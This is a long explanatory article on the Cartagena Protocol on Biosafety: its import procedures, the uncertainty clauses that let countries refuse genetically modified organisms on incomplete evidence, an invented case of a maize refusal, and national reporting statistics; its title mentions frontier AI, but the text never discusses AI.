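# Lack-of-scientific-certainty clauses in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety: refusing imports on uncertain evidence, and whether the model fits frontier AI

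## The Cartagena Protocol and how a country decides on an import

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on moving living genetically modified organisms, such as seed, whole grain, live fish or microbes, across borders. It supplements the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Under the Protocol, a country can examine such an organism, and accept or refuse it, before the first shipment arrives. Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, but it is named after the Colombian city where earlier talks collapsed in 1999. It entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

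The Parties to the Convention ordered the talks in November 1995, and *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, dates the negotiation to 1996–2000. The preamble, in the Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), gives the governments' reasons. Biotechnology was spreading fast, the public worried about its effects on biodiversity, and many countries, especially developing ones, had little capacity to cope with the risks. The preamble also recognizes that the technology has great potential for human wellbeing if people use it safely, so the treaty is not a ban. It regulates how the importing country makes its decision but leaves the outcome to that country.

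Most countries belong to the Protocol, but some notable ones do not. On 6 July 2026 it had 173 Parties (172 countries and the European Union), according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The parent Convention has 196 Parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). No country has joined the Protocol since Sierra Leone in June 2020.

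The holes are where much of the world's genetically modified grain comes from. In the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, Argentina appears as a signatory of May 2000 and Canada as a signatory of April 2001, but neither ever ratified, and a signature alone does not make a state a Party. Australia and the United States never signed. Brazil did join, in November 2003, and Paraguay ratified a few months later, so the exporting side is not wholly absent. (The Biosafety Clearing-House is the Protocol's public database. Parties must report their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments and their final decisions to it, and it comes up at nearly every step below.)

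The treaty covers living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living organisms with a novel combination of genetic material that comes from modern biotechnology. "Living" means able to transfer or replicate genetic material, and includes viruses and sterile organisms. "Modern biotechnology" means laboratory work on DNA and other nucleic acids, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, where these overcome natural barriers to reproduction and are not traditional breeding techniques. A kernel of modified maize is therefore an LMO, but the starch milled from it is not, so the import procedures do not apply to the starch.

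The Protocol is known for two nearly identical paragraphs, Article 10(6) on LMOs for release into the environment and Article 11(8) on LMOs for use as food, feed or raw material for processing. Under these "uncertainty clauses", a lack of scientific certainty about how much harm an LMO could do to biodiversity in the importing country (the clauses also mention human health) "shall not prevent" the country from deciding to avoid or minimise the harm. A country may therefore refuse an import, or attach conditions to it, while the evidence is still uncertain. It may also approve the import, since neither clause requires refusal.

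Summaries of the clauses tend to overstate them. LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, says that states may ban imports "even if no scientific evidence exists" of harm. This goes too far, at least for LMOs meant for release, because the authority must have a risk assessment whatever it decides.

The clauses apply an older idea, the precautionary approach, to one class of goods. The usual statement of this approach is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Article 1 of the Protocol ties the treaty's objective to that principle. A risk assessment is a structured evaluation of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Under Article 15 it must be scientifically sound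 and based, at a minimum, on information the exporter supplies and other available scientific evidence. This section covers the procedure first because an official who gets it wrong may never reach the harder questions of how much uncertainty is enough and what the assessment must contain.

### Sorting the organism

An official with a file on the desk has to settle what the organism is for, because the purpose determines which rules apply.

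| Purpose of the shipment | What the importing country does | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Release into the environment, such as seed for planting | Runs the full procedure, "advance informed agreement", before the first shipment | 7–10, 12 |
| Direct use as food or feed, or for processing | Decides under its own domestic law, or under a fallback if it has none | 11 |
| Contained use, such as work in a closed laboratory | Skips advance informed agreement if the work meets its own containment standards | 6(2) |
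| Transit to another country | Skips advance informed agreement, but may regulate the transport | 6(1) |
| Medicines for humans that other international agreements or organisations cover | Stands outside the Protocol for these shipments, but may still demand a risk assessment | 5 |

The exemptions in the bottom three rows apply only to the treaty's procedure and do not limit a country's own powers. A Party may still subject any LMO, including laboratory strains and medicines, to a risk assessment before it decides on import. The Parties can also jointly exempt an LMO from the procedure by identifying it as unlikely to do harm (Article 7(4)). If adequate safety measures are in place and it tells the Clearing-House beforehand, an importing country can exempt a class of imports or let shipments travel at the same time as the notification (Article 13). Groups of countries can make their own arrangements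 instead, provided these do not give less protection than the Protocol (Article 14).

The Protocol separates seed from commodities by declared use, and this sorting fails when someone plants grain that was imported as a commodity. The same maize kernel is a release LMO if it is shipped as seed and a commodity if it is shipped as grain, and the grain will usually still grow. Article 18 requires the documents with a commodity cargo to state that it "may contain" LMOs and that they are not intended for release, but a farmer who buys imported grain at a market and sows it will never see those documents. An importing country that worries about this has to deal with it when it assesses the commodity, for instance by requiring mills near the port to grind the grain.

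### Organisms for release: notification

Advance informed agreement applies before the first intentional shipment of a particular LMO into a country. Under Article 8, the exporting Party starts the procedure by notifying the importing country in writing or requiring the exporter to do so. The notification must include at least the information listed in Annex I. The exporting Party must also have a law that makes the exporter responsible for the accuracy of that information. This matters a lot to an importing authority without its own laboratory, which has to take most of the data on trust.

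The notification goes to the "competent national authority", the office each Party designates to receive it. Kenya's is the National Biosafety Authority, whose mandate covers the transfer, handling and use of genetically modified organisms, according to KBC's *NBA reaffirms commitment to biosafety, environmental protection* (2026). In June 2026 the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol (2026), which follows up on Parties' obligations, listed 13 Parties that had not supplied details of a competent national authority, among them Algeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. An exporter to one of these countries has no one to notify, or has to guess which ministry will accept the notification.

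The larger difficulty arises when the exporter is outside the Protocol. Suppose the seed comes from Iowa. The duty in Article 8 falls on "the Party of export", and the United States is not a Party, so no American official has a treaty obligation to notify anyone or to guarantee the data. Article 3 also defines "import" as movement into one Party from another Party, so on a literal reading, Articles 8 to 10 do not govern the Iowa shipment at all.

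Under Article 24, trade between Parties and non-Parties must be "consistent with the objective" of the Protocol. The article sets no deadlines and prescribes no forms. An importing country can add its own requirements through a bilateral agreement or, more simply, through a domestic law that makes anyone who wants to import an LMO apply first, wherever it comes from. A country that relies on the treaty alone may receive seed from a non-Party without being notified first.

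### Acknowledgement within 90 days

The importing country must acknowledge the notification in writing within ninety days of receiving it. The acknowledgement must give the date of receipt, which fixes the later deadline, and state whether the notification appears complete. It must also state whether the authority will follow its own domestic rules, which have to be consistent with the Protocol, or the procedure in Article 10.

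Within the same ninety days, the authority must also make an easily overlooked choice under Article 10(2). It tells the notifier either that the shipment may proceed only after written consent, or that it may proceed after at least ninety days without written consent. Under the second option, the shipment can go ahead if the authority says nothing more. An official who wants to keep control of the outcome should explicitly choose written consent within the first ninety days.

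If the importing country does not acknowledge the notification within ninety days, this does not imply consent under Article 9(4), and the shipment still cannot enter. But the exporter then has no confirmed date of receipt, and the two sides can argue about when the longer period for making a decision began.

### The assessment

The risk assessment comes between acknowledgement and decision. Article 15 requires the importing country to ensure that an assessment is carried out for every decision under Article 10. The country may require the exporter to carry out the assessment and the notifier to pay for it.

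Governments' reports on their own offices suggest there is good reason for these provisions. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB* tallies the Parties' fifth national reports. Of the 149 Parties that answered the questions on resources, 44 had no money for biosafety in the national budget. Of the 101 that rated their funding, 63 called it inadequate, including all 27 African Parties that answered. The reports also show that 136 Parties had qualified biosafety staff, but 48 of those had between one and four people, and 84 of the 136 considered their number too small. These are self-assessments, and a ministry has some incentive to understate its resources in a report that donors read. Still, two or three people can hardly check a full file of genetic and ecological data, so officials in many countries are likely to rely mainly on the exporter's own assessment and have to judge what it leaves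 out.

### The decision within 270 days

The authority must give its decision in writing, to the notifier and to the Clearing-House, within 270 days of receiving the notification. Article 10(3) offers four possibilities:

- approve the import, with or without conditions, and explain how the decision applies to later imports of the same LMO;
- prohibit the import;
- ask for additional relevant information;
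- extend the period by a defined length of time.

Only approval and prohibition end the procedure. If the authority requests more information, the days it spends waiting do not count towards the 270. For a notification that arrives on 1 March, the acknowledgement is due on 30 May and the decision on 26 November. If the authority asks for field data on 1 July and receives them on 29 September, those 90 days are not counted, and the decision is due on 24 February of the following year. The authority can also extend the deadline by setting a new period and telling the notifier.

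Article 10 sets no limit on requests for information or on extensions, so an authority could keep delaying its decision as long as it gives written notice each time. Exporters can object to this open-ended delay. The defence is that an office with three employees, facing a novel organism, may need the time, and that a fixed limit would push it towards a hasty refusal as easily as a hasty approval.

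The authority must make a decision, but if the 270 days run out without one, Article 10(5) again provides that silence does not imply consent. The shipment stays out, provided the authority asked for written consent at the acknowledgement stage. This rule keeps weak administrations from losing control of their borders by missing a deadline. It leaves the exporter with neither an approval nor a refusal, and so with no reasons to contest and no decision to have reviewed. The exporter's own government can complain that the importing country has missed a treaty deadline, but the Protocol does not turn the delay into a right to ship.

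### Written reasons

Every decision under Article 10(3) must give reasons, unless the authority consents without conditions. This duty covers refusals and conditional approvals and, on the plain text, also requests for more information and extensions of the decision period.

Much of the reasoning becomes public. The Clearing-House receives the final decision and, under Article 20, a summary of the risk assessment. A notifier may mark information as confidential, but Article 21 does not protect the notifier's name and address, a general description of the LMO, the summary of the risk assessment, or any plans for emergency response. Parties must also consult the public during decision-making, in accordance with their own laws, and publish the results (Article 23). An official should therefore write the reasons for readers beyond the applicant. A competing exporter or a foreign trade ministry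 may read them closely, and reasons written after a complaint are rarely as convincing as those in the original file.

In practice, some Parties fall short on publication. In 2026 the Compliance Committee listed seven Parties, including Paraguay and Gabon, that had reported partial biosafety measures but had published either none of them or only an outline framework from a donor project. An exporter cannot easily tell what rules such a country will apply, and cannot check a decision against them.

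### Food, feed and processing

Most LMOs in world trade travel as bulk commodities, and the negotiators agreed on a much lighter procedure for these. An exporter does not have to notify the importing country before shipping soybeans, for example. The procedure begins earlier, in the country that approves the crop.

A Party that makes a final decision on domestic use of an LMO, including whether to allow it on the market, must inform the other Parties through the Clearing-House within fifteen days if the LMO may be traded as food, feed or material for processing. Decisions on field trials are exempt. The notice must contain at least the information listed in Annex II. A Party that has told the Secretariat it lacks access to the Clearing-House receives a written copy, and any Party may ask the approving authority for more information.

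It is then up to each importing country to act. Under Article 11(4), a Party may decide on the import under its own domestic regulatory framework if that framework is consistent with the Protocol's objective. Article 11 sets no 270-day limit for these decisions and, unlike Article 10(4), does not require the Party to give reasons. National law determines the deadlines, forms and reasons, but the Party must still send its final decision and a summary of any Article 15 risk assessment to the Clearing-House.

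This design assumes that the importing country has a law and someone watching the database, but often it has neither in full. Of the 149 Parties in the Clearing-House's tally of national reports, 64 (43%) had all the necessary national measures in place and 69 (46%) had them partly in place. The other 16 had only temporary measures, only drafts or, in one case, nothing. The Compliance Committee was following 18 Parties with action plans for writing the missing rules, including Fiji, Liberia, Morocco and Lebanon, and eight more had not submitted the plan it had asked for. Progress is slow because, as the committee acknowledged, the technical staff who draft a biosafety bill have no control over whether a parliament passes it.

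Under Article 11(6), a developing country or one with an economy in transition that has no law of its own may declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide before the first import of a commodity LMO. It must base the decision on a risk assessment under Annex III and make it within a predictable period of no more than 270 days. If it then fails to decide, this counts as neither consent nor refusal unless the country has specified otherwise (Article 11(7)). This is less clear than the rule for seed, under which a failure to decide plainly does not count as consent.

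A wealthy country without a framework cannot use the fallback. The fallback also depends on a declaration, so a country with neither a law nor a declaration on file has no procedure under Article 11 in which to use the uncertainty clause, Article 11(8). That clause removes one objection to a decision but does not create the authority to make the decision or give customs officers the power to hold a ship.

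The fallback covers LMOs "on which information has been provided" under the fifteen-day rule, which binds only Parties. If the United States approves a new soybean and no Party has posted its own approval, a literal reader could argue that the fallback does not cover the bean. The Protocol requires Parties only to encourage non-Parties to contribute information to the Clearing-House voluntarily. For a poor importer that buys mainly American, Canadian or Argentine grain, a short domestic statute requiring approval before the first import would give it more control than Article 11(6) does.

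### Reopening a decision

Under Article 12(1) of the Protocol, an importing country may review and change a decision at any time in the light of new scientific information on potential adverse effects. It must then, within thirty days, inform the Clearing-House and every notifier who had previously notified movements of that LMO, and give its reasons. This power covers approvals as well as refusals, so a country can withdraw an exporter's seed permit because of new evidence.

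Requests from the other side follow Article 12(2). The exporting Party or the notifier may ask for a review of a decision under Article 10 on either of two grounds:

- circumstances have changed in a way that may influence the outcome of the risk assessment;
- additional relevant scientific or technical information has become available.

The requester only has to "consider" one of these to be true. The importing country must respond in writing within ninety days and give its reasons, but it does not have to change its decision.

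In practice the right to a review is limited. The request goes to the country that made the decision, and often to the same few people. The right covers only decisions under Article 10, so if a country refuses grain under Article 11, the exporter can appeal only if that country's domestic law allows it. The government of a non-Party cannot make a request as a "Party of export", and whether one of its companies counts as a "notifier" will probably depend on how the importing country has written its rules.

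A country that refuses an LMO because the data are too thin has no duty under Article 12, or elsewhere in the Protocol, to seek better data or to revisit the refusal after a set number of years. If nobody asks for a review, the refusal can stand indefinitely.

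## When uncertain evidence is enough to refuse an import

An official who has met every deadline may still lack evidence when the decision is due. For example, the exporter's field trials may come from another continent, and nobody may have studied the plant alongside the importing country's wild species. Articles 10(6) and 11(8) cover this situation, but each puts several conditions into one long sentence, which is easier to understand once one knows what each camp in the negotiations wanted.

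### How the negotiators arrived at the wording

Gupta (2001), in *Advance Informed Agreement*, compares the criteria that three camps wanted for import decisions. The main exporters of modified crops negotiated as the Miami Group, made up of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. In 1998 the United States had 74% of the world's area of modified crops, Argentina 15% and Canada 10%. The group wanted decisions to rest only on a sound scientific risk assessment compatible with WTO rules. The Global Industry Coalition, which represented more than 2,200 firms, supported this position. Both feared that importers would use precaution as a cover for protectionism. One American delegate told Gupta that the Rio wording was "so wide-open that you can drive a truck through it".

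The European Union accepted the risk assessment but wanted precaution to be a further legitimate ground for refusing imports, while public opposition to modified crops was growing in Europe. The Like-Minded Group of developing countries supported the EU but cared more about socio-economic effects, such as dependence on foreign seed owners and the loss of traditional livelihoods. Neither camp was willing to defer to the WTO.

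Nearly everyone in the negotiations accepted that the treaty should mention precaution. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, governments disagreed about whether to call it a "principle" or an "approach", and whether it belonged in the operative articles or only in the preamble and the objective. Opponents of an operative clause argued that the treaty itself was already a precaution, since nobody had proved any specific damage from living modified organisms. Supporters answered that some uncertainty would remain even after a proper risk assessment, particularly in environments where nobody had experience with them.

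The supporters got their operative clause. After negotiators settled the wording for Article 10, they copied it into Article 11 without further debate. The exporters got the word "approach", a duty to assess risks in a scientifically sound manner, and a clause that never mentions precaution. They did not get the right to demand a review when they had reasonable evidence that a decision had no scientific basis.

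Afterwards, both sides said the text supported their position. The EU and environmental groups celebrated the first precautionary clause in the operative part of a global environmental treaty. The US State Department maintained in a February 2000 fact sheet that the language did not replace science-based decisions. The sentence gives some support to both readings, depending on which words one stresses.

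### The sentence as a set of questions

The official must first decide whether there is a "lack of scientific certainty". The answer will nearly always be yes, because no international definition of scientific uncertainty exists and ecologists can almost never be certain about a new organism in a new place. The official should still state exactly what is uncertain. "Nobody has measured how often this maize fertilises the wild grass beside our fields" is better than "The effects of this maize are unknown", because someone can check it.

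The uncertainty must also be "due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge", in the wording that the Centre for International Law reproduces. An official's failure to read the available studies does not count as insufficient information. The word "relevant" excludes gaps that could not change the decision. Missing data on river fish, for example, would matter little to a decision on a cereal for dry highlands.

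The most contested word is "extent". The missing knowledge must concern "the extent of the potential adverse effects", and Gupta points out that this could require scientific evidence that an adverse effect exists before anyone may take precautions because its size is uncertain. The German international lawyer Markus Böckenförde argues in *The Operationalization of the Precautionary Approach in International Environmental Law Treaties* that a government may act when there is enough evidence of a risk and only its extent is unclear, but not when scientists do not yet know the nature of the risk. He therefore considers the clause more a façade than an advance, although he concedes that measures under it may be very effective.

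The wider reading is probably the better one. The clause is about *potential* effects, and the extent of a potential effect may turn out to be zero. Under Annex III, missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate an absence of risk. Mackenzie and colleagues also consider the clause relevant where there is too little information even to carry out a risk assessment, which would make little sense if the importing country first had to establish the risk. An official can avoid depending on the wider reading by naming a specific harm, explaining how the LMO could cause it, and showing that the uncertainty is about how often or how badly it would happen. The choice of reading matters only when the official can say no more than that the organism is new.

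The harm must also fall "in the Party of import", so a government cannot use the clause to protect a neighbour's forests or the exporter's farmland. (Articles 16(3) and 17 deal separately with LMOs that spread across borders by accident.) It must also be harm to the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". Mackenzie and colleagues describe two readings of this phrase. Health may count only when the harm to people results from harm to biodiversity, or it may count independently, in which case pollen that is more allergenic would be enough. The negotiators left this open, and Parties have some latitude. An official whose only worry is food safety would do better to rely on food law as well.

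Finally, the decision must be "as appropriate" and must aim "to avoid or minimize" the harm. A refusal whose real purpose is to protect a local seed company fails this test. "Avoid" covers a refusal, while "minimize" suggests allowing the import under conditions, such as isolation distances between fields, border rows of unmodified plants to catch pollen, or a ban on planting in certain areas. The treaty does not define "appropriate", but an official who refuses should be ready to explain why such conditions would not be enough. Article 16(2) supports this caution because it obliges Parties to impose measures based on risk assessment "to the extent necessary to prevent adverse effects", and an exporter can read "necessary" as a limit on those measures as well as a duty to impose them.

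### How it differs from Rio Principle 15

| | Rio Principle 15 | Uncertainty clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Potential adverse effects, with no minimum size |
| What is missing | Full scientific certainty | Scientific certainty about the extent of the effects, because of insufficient information and knowledge |
| Measures | Cost-effective ones that prevent environmental degradation | An import decision, as appropriate, that avoids or minimises the effects |
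| What follows | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone the measures | Uncertainty does not prevent the decision |

An importing country has to show less under the Protocol than under Principle 15. It does not have to show that the damage would be serious or irreversible, or that refusing the import is cost-effective. The lack of a cost-effectiveness test helps poor countries considerably, because they lack the data for a cost-benefit study of a new seed. But the Protocol, unlike Principle 15, specifies what the uncertainty must be about and what must have caused it.

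An exporter would have only a weak argument that Principle 15's threshold of serious or irreversible damage applies to import decisions. Article 1 ties the Protocol's objective to Principle 15, but Articles 10(6) and 11(8) state their own conditions in detail, and the negotiators, who knew the Rio text, did not repeat the threshold there.

Some scholars use Article 1 in the opposite direction, arguing that when damage would be serious or irreversible, the freedom to act under Article 10(6) becomes a duty. Böckenförde rejects this, and he seems to be right. Under Principle 15, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing, but a government may have other reasons to accept a risk, such as the benefits it expects from the crop.

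### Annex III, step by step

The risk assessment is where the official finds out whether there is a gap and what it concerns. Annex III sets out the work in six steps:

1. Identify any new characteristics of the LMO, in its genes or in the grown organism, that may harm biodiversity in the place where it is likely to end up.
2. Evaluate how likely each harm is, given how much contact that environment will have with the LMO.
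3. Evaluate the consequences if the harm occurs.
4. Estimate the overall risk from the likelihood and the consequences.
5. Recommend whether the risks are acceptable or manageable, and name ways to manage them where necessary.
6. Where the level of risk is uncertain, request further information on the specific concern, apply risk management, or monitor the LMO after release.

The assessor works case by case, so an assessment of a crop in one country may not be enough for another with different wild plants and insects. The Annex mentions centres of origin, the regions where a crop first arose, as a detail to consider. The assessor also compares the LMO with its unmodified parent. If ordinary maize already crosses with a wild grass, crossing alone is not a new risk, so the assessor looks at whether the inserted gene changes the result. This comparison does not excuse the exporter from testing.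 Gupta recounts a bitter dispute over a related idea, "substantial equivalence", under which regulators compare tested characteristics of a modified food with those of its conventional counterpart. International expert meetings endorsed it, but critics in *Nature* called it pseudo-scientific because they thought it discouraged biochemical and toxicological tests.

The Protocol also does not define "scientifically sound". Mackenzie and colleagues suggest it could include peer review, appropriate statistics and a review of all the relevant information, and they take "transparent" to mean that others could repeat the steps. Gupta writes that the Protocol demands a *quantitative* assessment, but that word does not appear in the text, and Mackenzie and colleagues accept a risk expressed in words. This matters to a small office, which can often defend "unlikely, but severe and hard to reverse"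 when it could not defend a percentage.

Under paragraph 4 of the Annex, when scientists know too little or disagree, an assessor should not "necessarily" conclude from this that the risk is high or low, that it is acceptable or that there is none. So an exporter cannot argue that a seed is safe because no one has found harm, and an official cannot argue that it is dangerous because no one has studied it. The word "necessarily" still allows an assessor to draw some conclusions from a lack of findings. If twenty good studies tested for an effect and found none, the assessor may reasonably take this as a sign of low risk, but can conclude very little if nobody has looked for the effect.

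The sixth step does not list refusal as an option, so an exporter will argue that the importing country should ask questions, set conditions or monitor before it prohibits anything. However, these are only ways in which uncertainty "may" be addressed, and the step concerns the assessment, whereas the power to prohibit is in Article 10. Monitoring is also limited because it detects a gene's spread only after it has happened, and by then, as Mackenzie and colleagues note, recall is likely to be virtually impossible.

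### Does a refusal need a risk assessment?

Articles 10(1) and 15(2) together quite clearly require an assessment for every decision on seed and other LMOs meant for release. The argument for an exception is that some organisms are too poorly understood to assess, so requiring an assessment would make the clause useless for the organisms we know least about.

But a complete inability to assess should be rare, because the notification must include an existing risk assessment. An assessor who reaches the second step and writes "likelihood unknown", with an explanation, has still made an assessment. An official who refuses seed should write at least a short assessment that shows where the reasoning stops for lack of data.

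Commodities are different because Article 11(4) leaves decisions on importing them to national law. Article 15(2) does not mention those decisions, and the Protocol expressly requires an Annex III assessment only from countries that use the fallback in Article 11(6). A statute that let a minister refuse grain without any assessment would therefore be hard to challenge under the Protocol. The counterargument is that Article 11(8) concerns uncertainty due to insufficient information, and a government can hardly show that information is insufficient without examining what exists. In practice, the minister would need something close to an assessment, and trade law may require one even if the Protocol does not.

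### A right, or one objection fewer?

Mackenzie and colleagues write that a country that meets the conditions has a right to base its decision on precaution, and Böckenförde also speaks of a right. The clause itself provides only that uncertainty "shall not prevent" a decision. On this reading, an exporter can no longer argue that an import must be proved harmful before a country may prohibit it, but the importing country gains no new power, since Article 10(3) already lets it prohibit an import.

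Within the Protocol, it hardly matters whether the clause grants a right to refuse or only removes one objection to refusing. It would matter if an exporter complained under another treaty, because a government could cite a right as its justification but would otherwise need to find one elsewhere. The wording favours the narrower reading, since the clause does not use "may". The negotiators usually chose that word to grant a permission, as in Article 11(4) on commodities, Article 12(1) on reviews and Article 26 on socio-economic considerations. The best argument for a right is that the clause's supporters asked for one and believed they had got it.

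### Who has to prove what

The Protocol does not assign the burden of proof. In practice the exporter carries much of it, because the exporter supplies the data and its shipment stays out until the authority decides.

To refuse an import under the Protocol, an official must show that a specific harm is possible and that the evidence does not settle how likely or how severe it is. The official does not have to prove harm. If the exporter produces evidence that settles this, the official needs a new argument. The Protocol does not adopt the rule, favored by some advocates of precaution, that exporters must prove a product is safe. That rule would fit badly with Annex III, which forbids automatically treating missing knowledge as danger.

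### A refusal without an end date

Gupta notes that the Protocol sets no date for reviewing a precautionary refusal, but she gives this little weight because the WTO's SPS Agreement is also vague, requiring review only "within a reasonable period of time". That seems too relaxed, because the same SPS provision also requires the government to seek additional information, and the Protocol's uncertainty clauses do not.

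The argument for allowing such refusals is that poor countries cannot pay for ecological research on every seed a foreign company wants to sell, while the company has both the money and the motive to do it. But a blanket refusal can also block the research that would resolve the uncertainty. If the missing data concern local wild plants, someone has to study the LMO with those plants, and a country cannot do that if it refuses even seed for research. It is better to refuse commercial planting but allow research in a closed greenhouse, under the rules for contained use.

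### Hard cases

Suppose the hazard is known but its probability is not. For example, an insect-resistant plant kills a harmless beetle as well as the pest in the laboratory, but nobody knows how much of the plant the beetle would eat in the wild. This case satisfies even Böckenförde's narrow reading, so the remaining question is whether refusal is appropriate. Mackenzie and colleagues note that two risks with the same overall estimate may not be equally acceptable. A small chance of losing a rare species may be worse than a near certainty of slightly fewer common weeds. For the weeds, refusal would look excessive, and conditions on the import would probably be enough.

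The uncertainty clauses are harder to apply when experts disagree despite ample data. Annex III mentions a lack of "scientific consensus", but the uncertainty clauses mention only insufficient information and knowledge. An exporter can argue that fifty studies are sufficient information, even if scientists disagree about them. The official's best reply is that the clauses refer to knowledge as well as information, and scientists may have plenty of measurements without understanding the ecosystem well enough to interpret them. This reply works if the experts disagree about the ecology. If they agree on the likely effects and disagree only about whether these are tolerable, there is no scientific gap, and the official should present the refusal as a judgement about acceptable risk without using the uncertainty clauses.

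A state without laboratories may want to say that it lacks certainty because it cannot check the file. The clause does not quite cover this, since the uncertainty must come from gaps in the scientific information, not from a ministry's lack of staff. The difficulty is still real, as UN guidelines reproduced by Mackenzie and colleagues list 19 fields of expertise that an assessment may need, from entomology to toxicology. The state can ask for outside experts, but it will often have a sounder argument, which is that nobody has data on the effects *in its own territory*. This is likely to be true for a country without research stations, and it meets the wording of the clause.

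The clause helps least when a country fears losing export markets. A country that sells ordinary maize to buyers who reject modified maize may lose those buyers if the two mix. Article 26 lets Parties consider socio-economic effects, but only those "arising from the impact of living modified organisms" on biodiversity, and only consistently with their other international obligations. The buyers would leave because of their own preferences, regardless of any effect on biodiversity. A government could argue that losing local varieties would also mean losing the market for them, and this might succeed where farmers sell those varieties. Mackenzie and colleagues give examples more directly tied to biodiversity, such as indigenous communities losing access to genetic resources or traditions that depend on them.

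Tewolde Berhan Egziabher of Ethiopia, the developing countries' lead negotiator, called the draft article "useless" in 1999 because it deferred to other obligations. Gupta expects governments to respond by presenting economic worries as technical risks, and she describes India doing so in the negotiations. An official should not do this, because if internal minutes show that the ministry was worried about customers, the ecological reasons in the decision will look like a pretext.

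### A refusal of insect-resistant maize

The following case is invented. Verania lies in the region where farmers first domesticated maize. Its farmers plant many local varieties from saved seed, and teosinte, the wild grass from which maize descends, grows at the edges of their fields. A company in Norland wants to sell Verania seed of a maize that produces a protein toxic to stem-boring insects. Both countries are parties to the Protocol and members of the WTO.

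| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Verania's authority receives the notification, with a risk assessment made for Norland |
| 10 April 2025 | It acknowledges receipt and states that the import needs its written consent |
| 2 June 2025 | It asks for data on crossing with teosinte and local varieties, which stops the clock |
| 30 September 2025 | The company replies, and the clock starts again |
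| 12 February 2026 | The authority refuses the import, 16 days before the extended deadline of 28 February |

The company's data come from three seasons of trials in Norland, where teosinte does not grow. Its reply in September contains published evidence that maize and teosinte can cross. It has no data on whether hybrids with the new gene survive better than other teosinte when insects attack, and it calls the effect negligible. The authority has its own assessment done, at the company's expense, and gives these reasons:

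1. The gene could spread through pollen and saved seed into local maize and teosinte. Protected teosinte plants could then crowd out unprotected ones and reduce the variety within the wild populations. The protein could also kill insects that live on teosinte.
2. Maize and teosinte are known to cross, and Veranian farmers exchange seed between villages, so the gene has a plausible route.
3. Nobody has measured how often this crossing would happen in Verania or whether the hybrids would have an advantage. The trials in Norland could not show either. The likelihood and the size of the harm are therefore uncertain for lack of data.
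4. Verania is a centre of origin, and a gene that has entered wild populations would be very hard to remove.
5. Isolation distances would not work, because most farms are smaller than the distance required and farmers plant seed from their neighbours. Monitoring would find the gene too late.
6. The company may send seed for a two-season study of hybrids in closed greenhouses, which the authority will supervise. The authority will review the refusal by 30 June 2028, or earlier if new data arrive.

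The refusal rests mainly on the third reason, which fits the narrow reading of "extent" because the authority names the harm and how it could occur before saying that it does not know how large the harm would be. The Protocol did not require Verania to offer the study or the review date in the sixth reason. The authority's lawyers added them with the WTO in mind.

The authority's reasons omit two facts. First, the trade ministry had warned that foreign buyers of Verania's ordinary maize might buy elsewhere. The authority left this out because Article 26 does not cover it, but the warning is in the minutes. Second, Verania still imports the same modified maize as grain, on condition that mills at the port grind it. Norland will ask why the authority trusts that condition when any kernel that escapes the mill could be planted beside the same teosinte.

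## How often countries have refused imports, and on what grounds

Real refusals like Verania's are hard to find. Many more Parties have approved a living modified organism than have refused one, and those that refused have mostly not published their reasons on the Biosafety Clearing-House. One can roughly estimate how many Parties have refused an import, but not how many did so because the evidence was uncertain, which is the only situation in which the uncertainty clauses matter.

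### What Parties say they decided

Every few years, each Party reports on how it applies the Protocol, and the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adds up the answers. Three of the Secretariat's documents give comparable figures for seed and other LMOs meant for release. *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012) covers the 143 national reports received by the end of 2011. *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016) covers 124 reports, and *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) starts from the 99 complete reports received by January 2020.

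| Number of Parties that | Reports to 2011 | Reports to 2016 | Reports to January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| received a notification | 40 | 42 | 19 |
| took a decision | 35 | 34 | 15 |
| approved an import with conditions | 15 of 23 | 17 of 18 | 7 |
| approved an import without conditions | 4 of 23 | 3 of 18 | 2 |
| prohibited an import | 9 of 23 | 5 of 18 | 2 |

Only 23 Parties in 2011 and 18 in 2016 broke their decisions down by type, and one Party can appear in several rows.

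The number of Parties with refusals fell from nine to five and then two, but this does not show that refusals became rarer, because different Parties answered each time and the Secretariat changed its questions. In the first two rounds it asked whether a Party had *ever* received a notification or taken a decision, and in the last it asked only about the latest reporting period. In 2024 it re-examined the last round using 145 reports instead of 99 and found three Parties with refusals.

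Few Parties make import decisions, but among those that do, refusal is not so unusual. More than a third of the Parties that gave a breakdown of their decisions in 2011 had refused at least one import, and three said that all their decisions were refusals. These figures don't show how many imports were refused, since a Party that reported only refusals may have made only one decision. In 2016, five Parties reported refusals, and all five said these made up less than half of their decisions.

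Countries usually approve applications but attach conditions. In 2016, ten of the 18 Parties said that all their decisions were conditional approvals. Conditions, like refusals, can be a response to missing evidence. One Western government told the CBD Secretariat that "imposing controls is one method of managing scientific uncertainty". If other authorities think the same way, much of the clauses' use is in approvals, which a count of prohibitions leaves out.

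Requests for more data are also common. By 2011, 16 of the 23 Parties had answered at least some applications that way, compared with five that had extended a deadline. If an applicant never sends the data, it gets no approval, even though the authority hasn't had to issue a refusal.

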